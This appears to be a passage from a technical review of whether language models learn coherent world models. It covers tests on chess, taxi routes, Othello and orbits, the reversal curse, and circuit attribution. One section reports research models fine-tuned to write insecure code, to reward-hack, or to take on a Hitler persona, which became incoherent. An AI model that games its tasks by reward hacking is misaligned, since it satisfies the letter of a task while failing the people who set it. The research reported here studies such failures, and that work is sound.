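Chess is a natural next test because its rules are exact and a language model may have read many games. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o by giving it the first 5 to 50 moves of real games and asking it to write down the resulting board. The researchers scored each board by drawing random four-move sequences that were legal from it and checking how many were also legal on the real board. This carries over the idea that a state is defined by its possible futures. Counting wrong squares would be misleading because a board missing only a king can have more than 98% of its squares correct and still be an invalid chess position.

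The average score fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If each move had the same chance of being legal on both boards, these scores would correspond to 88% and 35% per move. Harang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's chance of producing a legal next move stayed near one throughout, which supports the same conclusion as the Connect-4 result. But writing out a board and keeping track of one are separate skills, and they acknowledge that a failure may come from the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer. Their test also doesn't compare two games that reach the same position.

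Random sampling can miss rare failures, so another approach is to search for them. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) construct legal chess games meant to make a model produce an illegal next move. They trained many models, on random and on high-quality games, and found that none was sound. A sound model only ever produces valid sequences. Some training methods and datasets improved soundness a great deal. Soundness is a stricter standard than good average performance, but it applies to one sequence at a time. A model could fail it and still be consistent, by making the same illegal move after every route to a position.

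### The choice of threshold

A language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so someone has to decide which probabilities count as acceptance. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi test with other thresholds:

| Threshold | Shortest: compression | Shortest: recall | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
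| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The values at 0.01 differ slightly from those in the first taxi table because they come from a separate set of samples. As the threshold falls, a model accepts more continuations. This makes equivalent trips look alike, but it also makes different trips look alike, so the random-walk model's recall collapses in the last row.

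Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, which is correct if coherent means a perfect score. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the random-walk model scores 0.79 for compression, 0.97 for recall and 1.00 for distinction precision, and a reader who saw only those scores would probably call it a fairly good map. The models' ranking is more robust than their scores. The random-walk model had the highest compression score at every threshold, and was best or tied for best when the researchers defined acceptance by a token's rank instead.

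The all-or-nothing scoring also makes small differences look large. If a model's acceptance flipped at random on one move in a thousand, and the 30 continuations had 25 moves each, the model would pass only 47% of the tests (0.999⁷⁵⁰), close to the random-walk model's 0.50. The random-walk model could therefore score 0.50 while treating two equivalent trips alike at nearly every step. The shortest-route model's compression score also fell as the number of two-way streets at the current intersection rose, as expected if each additional option were another chance for the model to treat the two trips differently. A score that measured how much the probabilities differ, as well as whether they cross a threshold, would help to separate frequent large differences from rare small ones.

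### When a good predictor should fail

The compression test assumes that the route to a state does not affect what comes next. This holds for which moves are legal, but the models were trained to predict which moves drivers or players make. In the data with traffic, a driver avoiding a street suggests that it is slow in that version of the city, which helps predict the rest of the trip. The ideal predictor that Shai and colleagues describe would use this information and give different probabilities after two routes to the same intersection, and some of these differences could cross the threshold. Championship openings may also contain clues about the players.

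So the scores of 0.05 for the model with traffic and 0.00 for the championship network partly measure something other than incoherence. Incoherence is a more likely explanation for the shortest-route model's score, since the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the car got there. But the test reaches its states by random walks, keeping only those in which every move has a probability above the threshold, and some of these trips may be unlike anything in the training data.

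Distinction recall has a related problem, because the test counts a legal turn as rejected when the model gives it almost no probability. A model with a perfect map that always takes the shortest route would reject legal turns in the wrong direction. A recall of 0.20 therefore reflects the model's preference for short routes as well as any gaps in its map, and compression is the fairer measure for models trained on goal-directed behaviour.

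A larger limitation is that the tester must already have the automaton, which provides the pairs of equivalent sequences and the list of valid continuations. Most subjects that people ask language models about have neither. Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation, and suspect that the ideas of compression and distinction will carry over to richer domains. A tester can do without an automaton by comparing a model only with itself. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) requires a model's whole distribution of responses to be the same across equivalent prompts. This also avoids the threshold, but a person still has to decide which prompts are equivalent, and for a question about tax law or history, people may disagree about exactly that.

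### A sound state, badly read out

Someone who thinks the model has an internal map could argue that its activations hold the right state, but its last layers convert that state into probabilities badly. The location probe's 91% score suggests this, although a probe can read the same location from two quite different sets of activations.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained new models on the same shortest routes. Their ordinary model had a compression score of 0.108, which confirms the original result. They then trained models to predict up to eight moves ahead, and added a penalty that ties the long-range predictions to the model's activations when it reaches those moves, to make the activations more similar for trips that share a future.

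This raised the average similarity between the model's internal activations for two equivalent trips from 0.693 to 0.851, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the compression score rose only to 0.143, and the share of routes that survived detours on 1% of moves rose from 0.692 to 0.733. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

These results fit the idea that the state is better than the output, but they don't establish it. At a similarity of 0.851, the states still differ, and the last layers may be sensitive to those differences. The lower distinction precision also suggests that some different states moved closer together. On a small artificial street network, Zhong and colleagues did compare equivalent states with unrelated ones. Similarity rose mostly between equivalent states, from 0.22 to 0.38, compared with a rise from 0.03 to 0.06 between unrelated ones.

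The clearest gap between a model's activations and its output appears in planning problems. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) trained Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion weights, to stack blocks and to deliver packages by plane. Whether trained on optimal plans, random walks, or random walks that never return to an earlier state, the model solved at least 97% of new problems the same size as those in training.

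Linear probes separated valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly in all the models, but the output probabilities often did not. In the block problems, every valid next action was more probable than every invalid one in 80% of test plans after training on random walks, 36% after training on random walks without returns, and 9% after training on optimal plans. In the delivery problems, the shares were 82%, 33% and 4%.

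The training data suggest a simple explanation. Optimal plans contain one good action at each step, and random walks without returns leave out every action that leads back to an earlier state, although many of the omitted actions are valid. Models trained on such data learn to give these actions low probability, even though the probes suggest that the models represent them as valid. This supports the objection to distinction recall, because a test based on probabilities can wrongly imply that a model does not represent an action as valid.

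This only partly supports the defence of internal maps. Emami and colleagues found that probes for the state itself could detect whether the arm was empty but did poorly at identifying which block stood on which. They also didn't test whether the information the probes found affects the model's choices.

The same study complicates the advice to train on random walks. When the researchers raised the number of blocks from at most five to between six and ten, the model trained on ordinary random walks reached none of its goals, though more than half of its plans still contained only valid actions. The model trained on optimal plans reached 59% of its goals with six blocks and 6% with ten, while the model trained on walks without returns reached 53% and 0%. The probes for valid actions stayed accurate in all three models. Emami and colleagues suggest that the ordinary random walks differed most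 from the new problems. Many of them doubled back and never got far from where they started, so the model learned which actions are allowed but got little practice in reaching a distant goal.

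## Does new learning spread to everything it bears on?

The fourth mark of coherence is that a change in one belief reaches whatever depends on it and stops where it no longer applies. When a street closed in the town of six intersections, one deletion corrected all fourteen affected trips in the map model, while correcting one stored route in the other model left thirteen wrong.

Researchers usually teach the new fact by fine-tuning, which means training a finished network further on a small new dataset. This makes the results harder to interpret, because they depend on both what the network had learned before and how fine-tuning changes its weights.

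### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A small dataset never fully determines what to predict for new cases, so every learner has to favour some patterns over others when it extrapolates. This tendency is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour patterns that depend only on the state.

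For a domain with a finite number of states, the test works like this:

1. Train a network to predict the next token of sequences from the domain.
2. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every sequence.
3. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and collect 100 sequences with the labels of their states.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples and record the labels it predicts for other sequences.
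5. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels, then compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

A state that is missing from the 100 examples has no correct label, so accuracy is beside the point. The researchers instead check whether two sequences with the same state get the same label. Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$ gives to sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for the state of $x$. The two measures are

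$$\text{R-IB} = P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB measures how consistently the network treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes sequences with different states. They resemble the compression and distinction metrics for taxi routes, but they apply to what a network learns next. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Labels assigned by coin flip agree half the time, so they presumably score 0 on the rescaled R-IB. If so, a score of 0.70 means that two sequences with the same state get the same label 85% of the time.

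### A walker on a line and the Othello board

The simplest domain is a walker on a line of up to five positions, who steps left, steps right or stays put. The other finite domain is Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network. Before the probe, all five always predicted legal moves on the five-position line, and did so at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. The table gives the scores for three of them, with five positions on the line. "None" refers to a network that started the same fine-tuning with random weights.

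| Network | Earlier training | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer | Next token | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM (an older design) | None | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM | Next token | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer alternative) | None | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
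| Mamba-2 | Next token | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

On the line, learning to predict moves made every network better at treating identical positions alike, though the scores fell as the line got longer. In Othello, the trained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating identical positions alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart.

The networks were more likely to confuse two different boards when both allowed exactly the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs, compared with 0.625 for boards that allow different moves, and all five kinds of network showed a gap in the same direction. The networks seem to extrapolate partly from which moves are legal, rather than from the whole board. They may still represent the rest of the board, as the Othello probes suggest, but give it little weight when they learn something new.

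A second experiment in the same paper makes the low Othello scores harder to interpret. Vafa and colleagues trained the networks on three new questions about the board. One was whether black or white has more discs, and the transformer already trained to predict moves answered it with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one that started from random weights. The earlier training had evidently taught the first transformer something about the board that helped it learn the new task, although its probe scores were no better than the other's.

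Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores also did better on these new questions, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. But they publish only the size of each correlation, and their tables suggest that the sign is negative. Combining the two scores as they do, as R-IB/(1 − D-IB), for all ten networks gives correlations with accuracy of about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, which match the published sizes. An untrained recurrent network has by far the highest combined score but some of the lowest accuracies. Its score is high because its labels are close to random, and random labels tend to differ between different boards. So the experiment doesn't show that a good probe score predicts good transfer.

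### Planets and the law of gravitation

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

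They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. It predicted very accurately in solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These are continuous, so two orbits almost never share a state exactly, and the probe needs a graded measure:

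$$\hat I(x,x') = -\min_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x)),\, \hat m_D(x')\big)\Big]$$

This measures how well the fine-tuned network's prediction for one input can be worked out from its prediction for another. In the planetary experiment, $h$ returns its input unchanged and $\ell$ is the squared error, so the measure is the negative of the average squared difference between the two predictions. The researchers compared it with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. They again used 100 small datasets in which each output was a linear function of the state.

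The transformer did not extrapolate like the oracle. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of the predictions:

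| Sample | Formula found |
|---|---|
| 1 | $F \propto \left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $F \propto \cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $F \propto \cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas leave out the distance altogether. From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

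Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample, which seems too strong. Each of the five samples, which they call "galaxies", is a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned network. Any simple law in those predictions should have turned up in all five. The different formulas suggest that no short formula fits, and that the search returned whatever fit each sample best. The network still fails to extrapolate by Newton's law, but this isn't evidence that it contains five separate laws.

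A small test of general language models without fine-tuning (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025) also gave mostly poor results. The prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labeling the numbers as forces.

### Ellipses instead of forces

A network can fail this test because it has no consistent model of orbits, or because its model differs from Newton's. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that both problems occur and that the training setup causes them.

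Liu and colleagues first criticize how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. At the start of training, a network has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that a linear map recovered the coordinates from its token representations only roughly (R² of about 0.86). In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that represents position this poorly would have difficulty computing a distance, let alone a force.

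They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added to make the predictions robust. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they were given. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

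The force result is less surprising than it looks. Two positions are enough to work out where the planet would go if it moved in a straight line, and the gap between that point and its actual next position is almost proportional to the force. A network given only two positions has to compute something close to this gap to predict well. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler dataset, in which the sun's pull doesn't vary between systems, and they didn't run the inductive bias probe on their networks.

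The ellipse result matters more for coherence, because a network that fits an ellipse to every orbit uses one consistent description and predicts well with it. But a quantity that is simple in terms of velocities and forces may be complicated in terms of ellipses, so such a network would extrapolate differently from the Newtonian oracle. A low score on the probe is therefore evidence against the candidate world model the researchers chose, but only weak evidence that the network has no unified model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a candidate, and suggest that future work find ways to construct one from the network's behaviour.

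### A city inferred from its distances

Results with language models and facts are more mixed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer something that no single training document contains. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to state the distance and direction between these places and known cities. One distance only puts a city somewhere on a circle, but several fix its position. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that none would reveal the location, and the researchers added noise to the distances.

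After training on about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, the models answered questions of a kind that the training data did not contain. On average, they named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food, they gave the correct one a probability of 57%, even though the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The training documents mentioned no food, so the models must have combined the location they inferred with what they already knew.

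The same thing happened with other hidden quantities. Models fine-tuned on single coin flips could give some information about the coin's bias. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities given by 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models were enough to sort 22 of them correctly by their coin's bias. Models trained on pairs of numbers such as "f(19) = 6" could often write down the function, in this case division by three with rounding down.

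But when a question required applying two learned functions one after the other, the models beat the baseline by only 6%. They also did poorly when the training data mixed two functions without naming them. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and note that they built special datasets to bring it out. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both models.

The city experiment may also be an easier test than it appears. The model had already learned many connected facts about Paris, and it only had to learn that "City 50337" was another name for it. With that link, it could use those facts to answer questions about the city's country and food. Adding a place that was absent from the model's earlier training would be a harder test of whether its knowledge of geography forms one structure.

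### "A is B" without "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a much simpler inference that models failed to make. They invented 30 people for each of two sets of facts, with descriptions such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and wrote 30 versions of each sentence. In one set, the name always came first, and in the other, the description did. Then they fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked about each fact in both directions:

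| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model might answer wrongly even if it has partly learned a fact, so the researchers also compared probabilities. Given a description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset. Enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents didn't change this, and neither did adding other facts in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern.

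They found a similar asymmetry in facts that GPT-4 had learned in its original training. It named a parent for 79% of celebrities, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed to name her son. This comparison is less controlled, because the researchers tested the reverse question only on pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences it was trained on.

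The models easily deduce "B is A" when "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the failure lies in what they store during training. Left-to-right prediction is a likely cause. When a model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of …", it predicts the name before it has seen the description, so that sentence doesn't train it to produce the name from the description.

Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, answered about 80% of reversed questions on a task where Llama answered none. A different fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved answers to reversed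 questions. They also explain that the problem persists after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, so many appear in only one order however much text there is.

Treutlein and colleagues trained models only to go from $x$ to $f(x)$, but the models could also go from $f(x)$ to $x$, so the reversal failure did not occur with these hidden functions. They suggest that this is because a simple function is a rule. A model that has learned that $f$ adds 14 can use its knowledge of arithmetic to subtract 14, whereas no rule leads from an invented film to its invented director. If they are right, new learning spreads where it connects with a structure the model already has, while an isolated fact stays in the form in which the model learned it.

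### Contradictions after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change answers that should have stayed the same. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions by asking a model the same question many times. They call two answers incompatible if no single agent could sincerely endorse both. They call a model incoherent on a question to the extent that its independent answers are incompatible.

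Many earlier studies measured how much a model's answers vary. Graham and colleagues object that even a perfectly coherent model's answers may vary, either because the question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently in different samples, or because the model is indifferent between the options. For example, a model forced to say which country's citizens it would save has to name one, and its choice may depend on trivial cues. When other researchers added a neutral option to such a test, GPT-4o chose it every time.

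They therefore wrote 175 short questions, either with high stakes or with a clearly desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question, and a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) sorted the answers into incompatible positions. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the incoherence is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Twenty compatible answers give $H = 0$. An even split between two positions gives 0.69, and nineteen compatible answers with one that conflicts with them give 0.20. The exponential $e^H$ converts $H$ into an effective number of positions, which is 2 for the even split and 1.22 for the single conflicting answer.

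Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average incoherence of 0.06, or 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all twenty answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. The other group was versions of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had fine-tuned on one narrow kind of material, mostly with recipes from research on misaligned models. Their incoherence was higher by 0.10 to 0.85. The most incoherent one, trained to answer coding requests with insecure code, scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities in twenty answers, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

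Another model had trained on harmless-looking personal details that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier researchers had reported that it took on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked "Who are you?" The new learning spread too far, because a model that had learned a fact about its own identity should not have applied it to the user.

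Some of this incoherence may come from general damage to the models. The models trained on insecure code and on reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task but not its purpose) were the most incoherent, and their scores on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78% and 74%, respectively. But the Hitler model scored 95% on the same test, so a model can become incoherent without getting worse at mathematics. Mixing in an equal share of ordinary examples brought two models trained on politically slanted economics answers back to the original model's level, although the researchers ran only a few such trials.

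Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, and they write that a good (low) score "does not certify a model as coherent". Their choice of questions may also favour the commercial models, because developers train those models to give settled answers to such questions.

Resampling also can't detect a belief that fails to spread. If a model names Tom Cruise's mother every time but fails to name her son every time, it gives the same answer to each question whenever it is resampled, so it scores zero for inconsistency on both. The route model of the town would also score zero, because it repeats the same stored route every time.

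### A fault of the network or of the fine-tuning

The original GPT-4.1 was consistent on questions where its fine-tuned versions contradicted themselves. Fine-tuning can therefore make a consistent model inconsistent, so a failure after fine-tuning may be weak evidence about the original network. The inductive bias probe is open to this objection because it trains each copy on only 100 examples of one artificial task.

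Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They leave the network's weights unchanged, train only a linear probe on its activations, and test the probe under conditions outside the training range. They report correlations above 0.90 with the true physical quantities, whereas methods that alter the network can reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the planetary experiment, fine-tuning greatly changed the network's deep layers. It lowered the error by discarding quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relying on the constant masses. This would explain why three of the five formulas contain masses but no distance.

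Fine-tuning doesn't always do such harm. In one simulation of turbulent gas, a fully fine-tuned network reached a correlation of 0.81, about the same as the 0.83 from the best frozen one. Fine-tuning can also make a poor network look good. In a simulated supernova, the original networks predicted badly, but the results looked good after fine-tuning because the network learned the answer during the test.

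Vafa and colleagues did test how some fine-tuning settings affect the scores. In Othello, increasing the training steps from 10 to 500 barely changed the transformer's scores, but increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered its R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853. The scores therefore depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. Their oracle also doesn't show that the fine-tuning could have worked, because it is given the true state and isn't fine-tuned. A better control would be a network that certainly represents and uses the state, fine-tuned in exactly the same way. If that network also failed, the problem would be the procedure.

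But a frozen probe doesn't answer the original question either, because it shows only that information about the force is available in the activations. If a network has that information but doesn't use it when it learns about forces, its new learning has failed to spread. That failure matters for predicting how a model will behave after further training, but it isn't evidence that the model lacked a map.

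In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations by training the same network in different ways. Park first trained a small transformer on seven geometric tasks, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The tasks used 5,075 real cities, identified only by code numbers. A map of the world appeared in the network's activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples of a single task involving them, mixed with some of the original data.

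When the new examples were about angles, the network could use the new cities to a significant extent in all the other tasks, but when the examples were about distances, it could use the cities only for distances. The network started with the same map in both cases, so the failure with distances doesn't show that the map was missing. The failure also limits the result of Treutlein and colleagues, whose models learned from distances, but about cities they already knew under another name.

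Park leaves two explanations open. The network may store cities in a partly separate form for the distance task, so that its map is what Kumar and colleagues call fractured. Or the map may be unified, and gradient descent may have found an easier way to fit the distances than placing the new cities on it. An experimenter could test this by skipping the fine-tuning and writing a new city's position directly into the activations, as researchers did with Othello discs. If the network then answered correctly on all seven tasks, it would have had one map all along, and the fine-tuning would have failed to add the new cities to it.

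## How attributions across a dataset are turned into a test

Researchers can score the parts of a network on each example in a dataset and measure how much the scores overlap. This is an alternative to behavioural tests, which can't show whether one mechanism handles many cases, and to fine-tuning, which changes the network under study.

### Heatmaps of image classifiers

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. A heatmap is an input attribution drawn over a picture, in which brighter pixels contributed more to the classifier's answer. A single heatmap can show that the classifier recognised a picture by something irrelevant, such as a coloured border, but it can't show how common the problem is. Checking the heatmaps for a large dataset by eye would take too long.

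In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the search. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for cues, and his name now stands for classifiers that get the right answer from the wrong evidence. The researchers computed a heatmap for every picture of interest, shrank the heatmaps to the same small size, and used spectral clustering to group them by similarity.

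Write $w_{ij}$ for the similarity of heatmaps $i$ and $j$, put these numbers in a matrix $W$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row. The number of groups then shows up in the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

Each group of heatmaps that has no similarity to the rest adds one eigenvalue of zero. Two pairs of identical heatmaps, with nothing in common between the pairs, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, while four identical heatmaps give 0, 4, 4 and 4. Real heatmaps usually have a little in common, so researchers count the eigenvalues close to zero and look for a gap after them.

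*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates the method with pictures of handwritten digits. Half of the zeros are red, and every other digit, including the remaining zeros, is white. A classifier can recognise a red zero by its colour alone but needs the shape for a white one. It may classify both correctly, so its accuracy wouldn't reveal the shortcut, but the heatmaps of the zeros should fall into two groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how clearly the groups within each class separate, which researchers can use to rank classes by how likely they are to contain a shortcut.

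Heatmaps are hard to compare when the inputs don't line up. A classifier may use the same mechanism for a dog on the left of a picture and a dog on the right, even though the two heatmaps have no bright pixels in common. Text is even harder to compare, because the fifth word plays a different role in different sentences. For language models, researchers can instead compare attributions to components such as attention heads, which have the same weights whatever the input.

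### From examples to a matrix

The whole test has six steps:

1. Choose examples that cover the range of interest, and pair each with a counterfactual, which is a similar input with a different right answer.
2. Score every component on every pair.
3. Enter the scores in an attribution matrix, one row per example.
4. Measure how far the rows overlap.
5. Look for directions or groups that many rows share.
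6. Ablate the components of each group, and check whether the examples in that group fail while the others survive.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) followed much of this plan with 1,000 examples for each of six tasks, from addition to benchmark questions that require general knowledge. They changed each prompt just enough to alter the right answer.

The scores depend on the choice of counterfactual, because a component that does the same thing on both inputs scores zero, however important it is. Suppose the pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A head that detects that the answer must be a place does so on both inputs, so it scores zero. If the counterfactual were "The Eiffel Tower is by", that head would get a nonzero score, and a head that identifies the tower would score zero. A researcher who used one kind of counterfactual for half of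 the dataset and another for the rest would find two groups of rows even if the model handled every example the same way.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually uniform examples. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to repeat the target. The counterfactual replaces the repeated words with other random words, which removes the clue to the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used only lower-case words of matched length, because rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalized. Any difference between the circuits for common and rare words therefore can't be due to the task itself.

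### Scoring every component

Activation patching gives the most direct score. Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ its counterfactual, and let $\ell$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer for $x$ to the right answer for $x'$. The score of component $k$ is the drop in $\ell$ when the researcher replaces its activity $h_k(x)$ with $h_k(x')$:

$$s_k = \ell(x) - \ell\big(x;\ h_k \leftarrow h_k(x')\big)$$

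This version tests whether the component is necessary. The earlier example with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum instead tested whether a component is sufficient, by restoring it in the counterfactual run. The two tests can give opposite results. For example, if two heads do the same job, replacing one changes nothing, but restoring either one can bring back the answer.

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component on each example. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, so a task with 1,000 examples would take up to 1.2 million runs. Patching single neurons instead would take up to about 350 million runs, because these models have as many as 350,208 neurons.

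Gradients make this affordable, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradient of $\ell$ for every component's activity at once. Multiplying it by the difference in activity gives an estimate of the patching score:

$$s_k \approx \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k}\bigg|_{x}$$

The estimate assumes that $\ell$ changes at a constant rate from $x$ to $x'$. Suppose a component's activity is 3 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and $\ell$ rises by 1 as the activity goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Patching lowers $\ell$ by 1. But the gradient at an activity of 3 is zero, so the estimate is also zero, which makes an essential component look irrelevant.

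Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over $m$ points on a straight line between the two inputs:

$$s_k \approx \big(h_k(x) - h_k(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k}\bigg|_{x' + \frac{i}{m}(x - x')}$$

The line runs between the lists of numbers that represent "Eiffel" and "Colosseum", because there is no word halfway between them. If the component's activity rises evenly along the line, five points give an estimate of 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, because only the first lies in the range where $\ell$ still changes. Fifty points give 3 × 16/50 = 0.96, close to the true value of 1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models for proteins, uses five steps. With five steps, 1,000 examples take 5,000 forward and backward passes, however many components the model has.

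Integrated gradients are still an approximation, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) warn in *Matryoshka Attribution* that gradient methods can miss components that patching would show to matter. Patching one component at a time is exact, but it misses interactions between components. Accounting for every interaction would take a run for each subset of components, or about 10⁷⁰ runs for 234 components. Zhang and colleagues describe one compromise, the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over subsets of the others. It would give two heads that do the same job half of the credit each, but even approximating it takes many runs.

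Many circuit studies can't show whether a model's understanding is coherent because they combine the examples before comparing them. *Induction Meets Biology* averages the scores of 500 pairs before choosing a circuit's components. Arora and colleagues train a single ranking of components for a whole task, rewarding rankings whose top components preserve the model's behaviour at any cut-off. Their method leads a public benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Both approaches work for finding one good circuit, but they leave no separate scores for each example to compare. If half of the examples use one pair of components and half use a different pair, averaging gives all four components the same score and produces a circuit that no example uses.

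### What each view predicts

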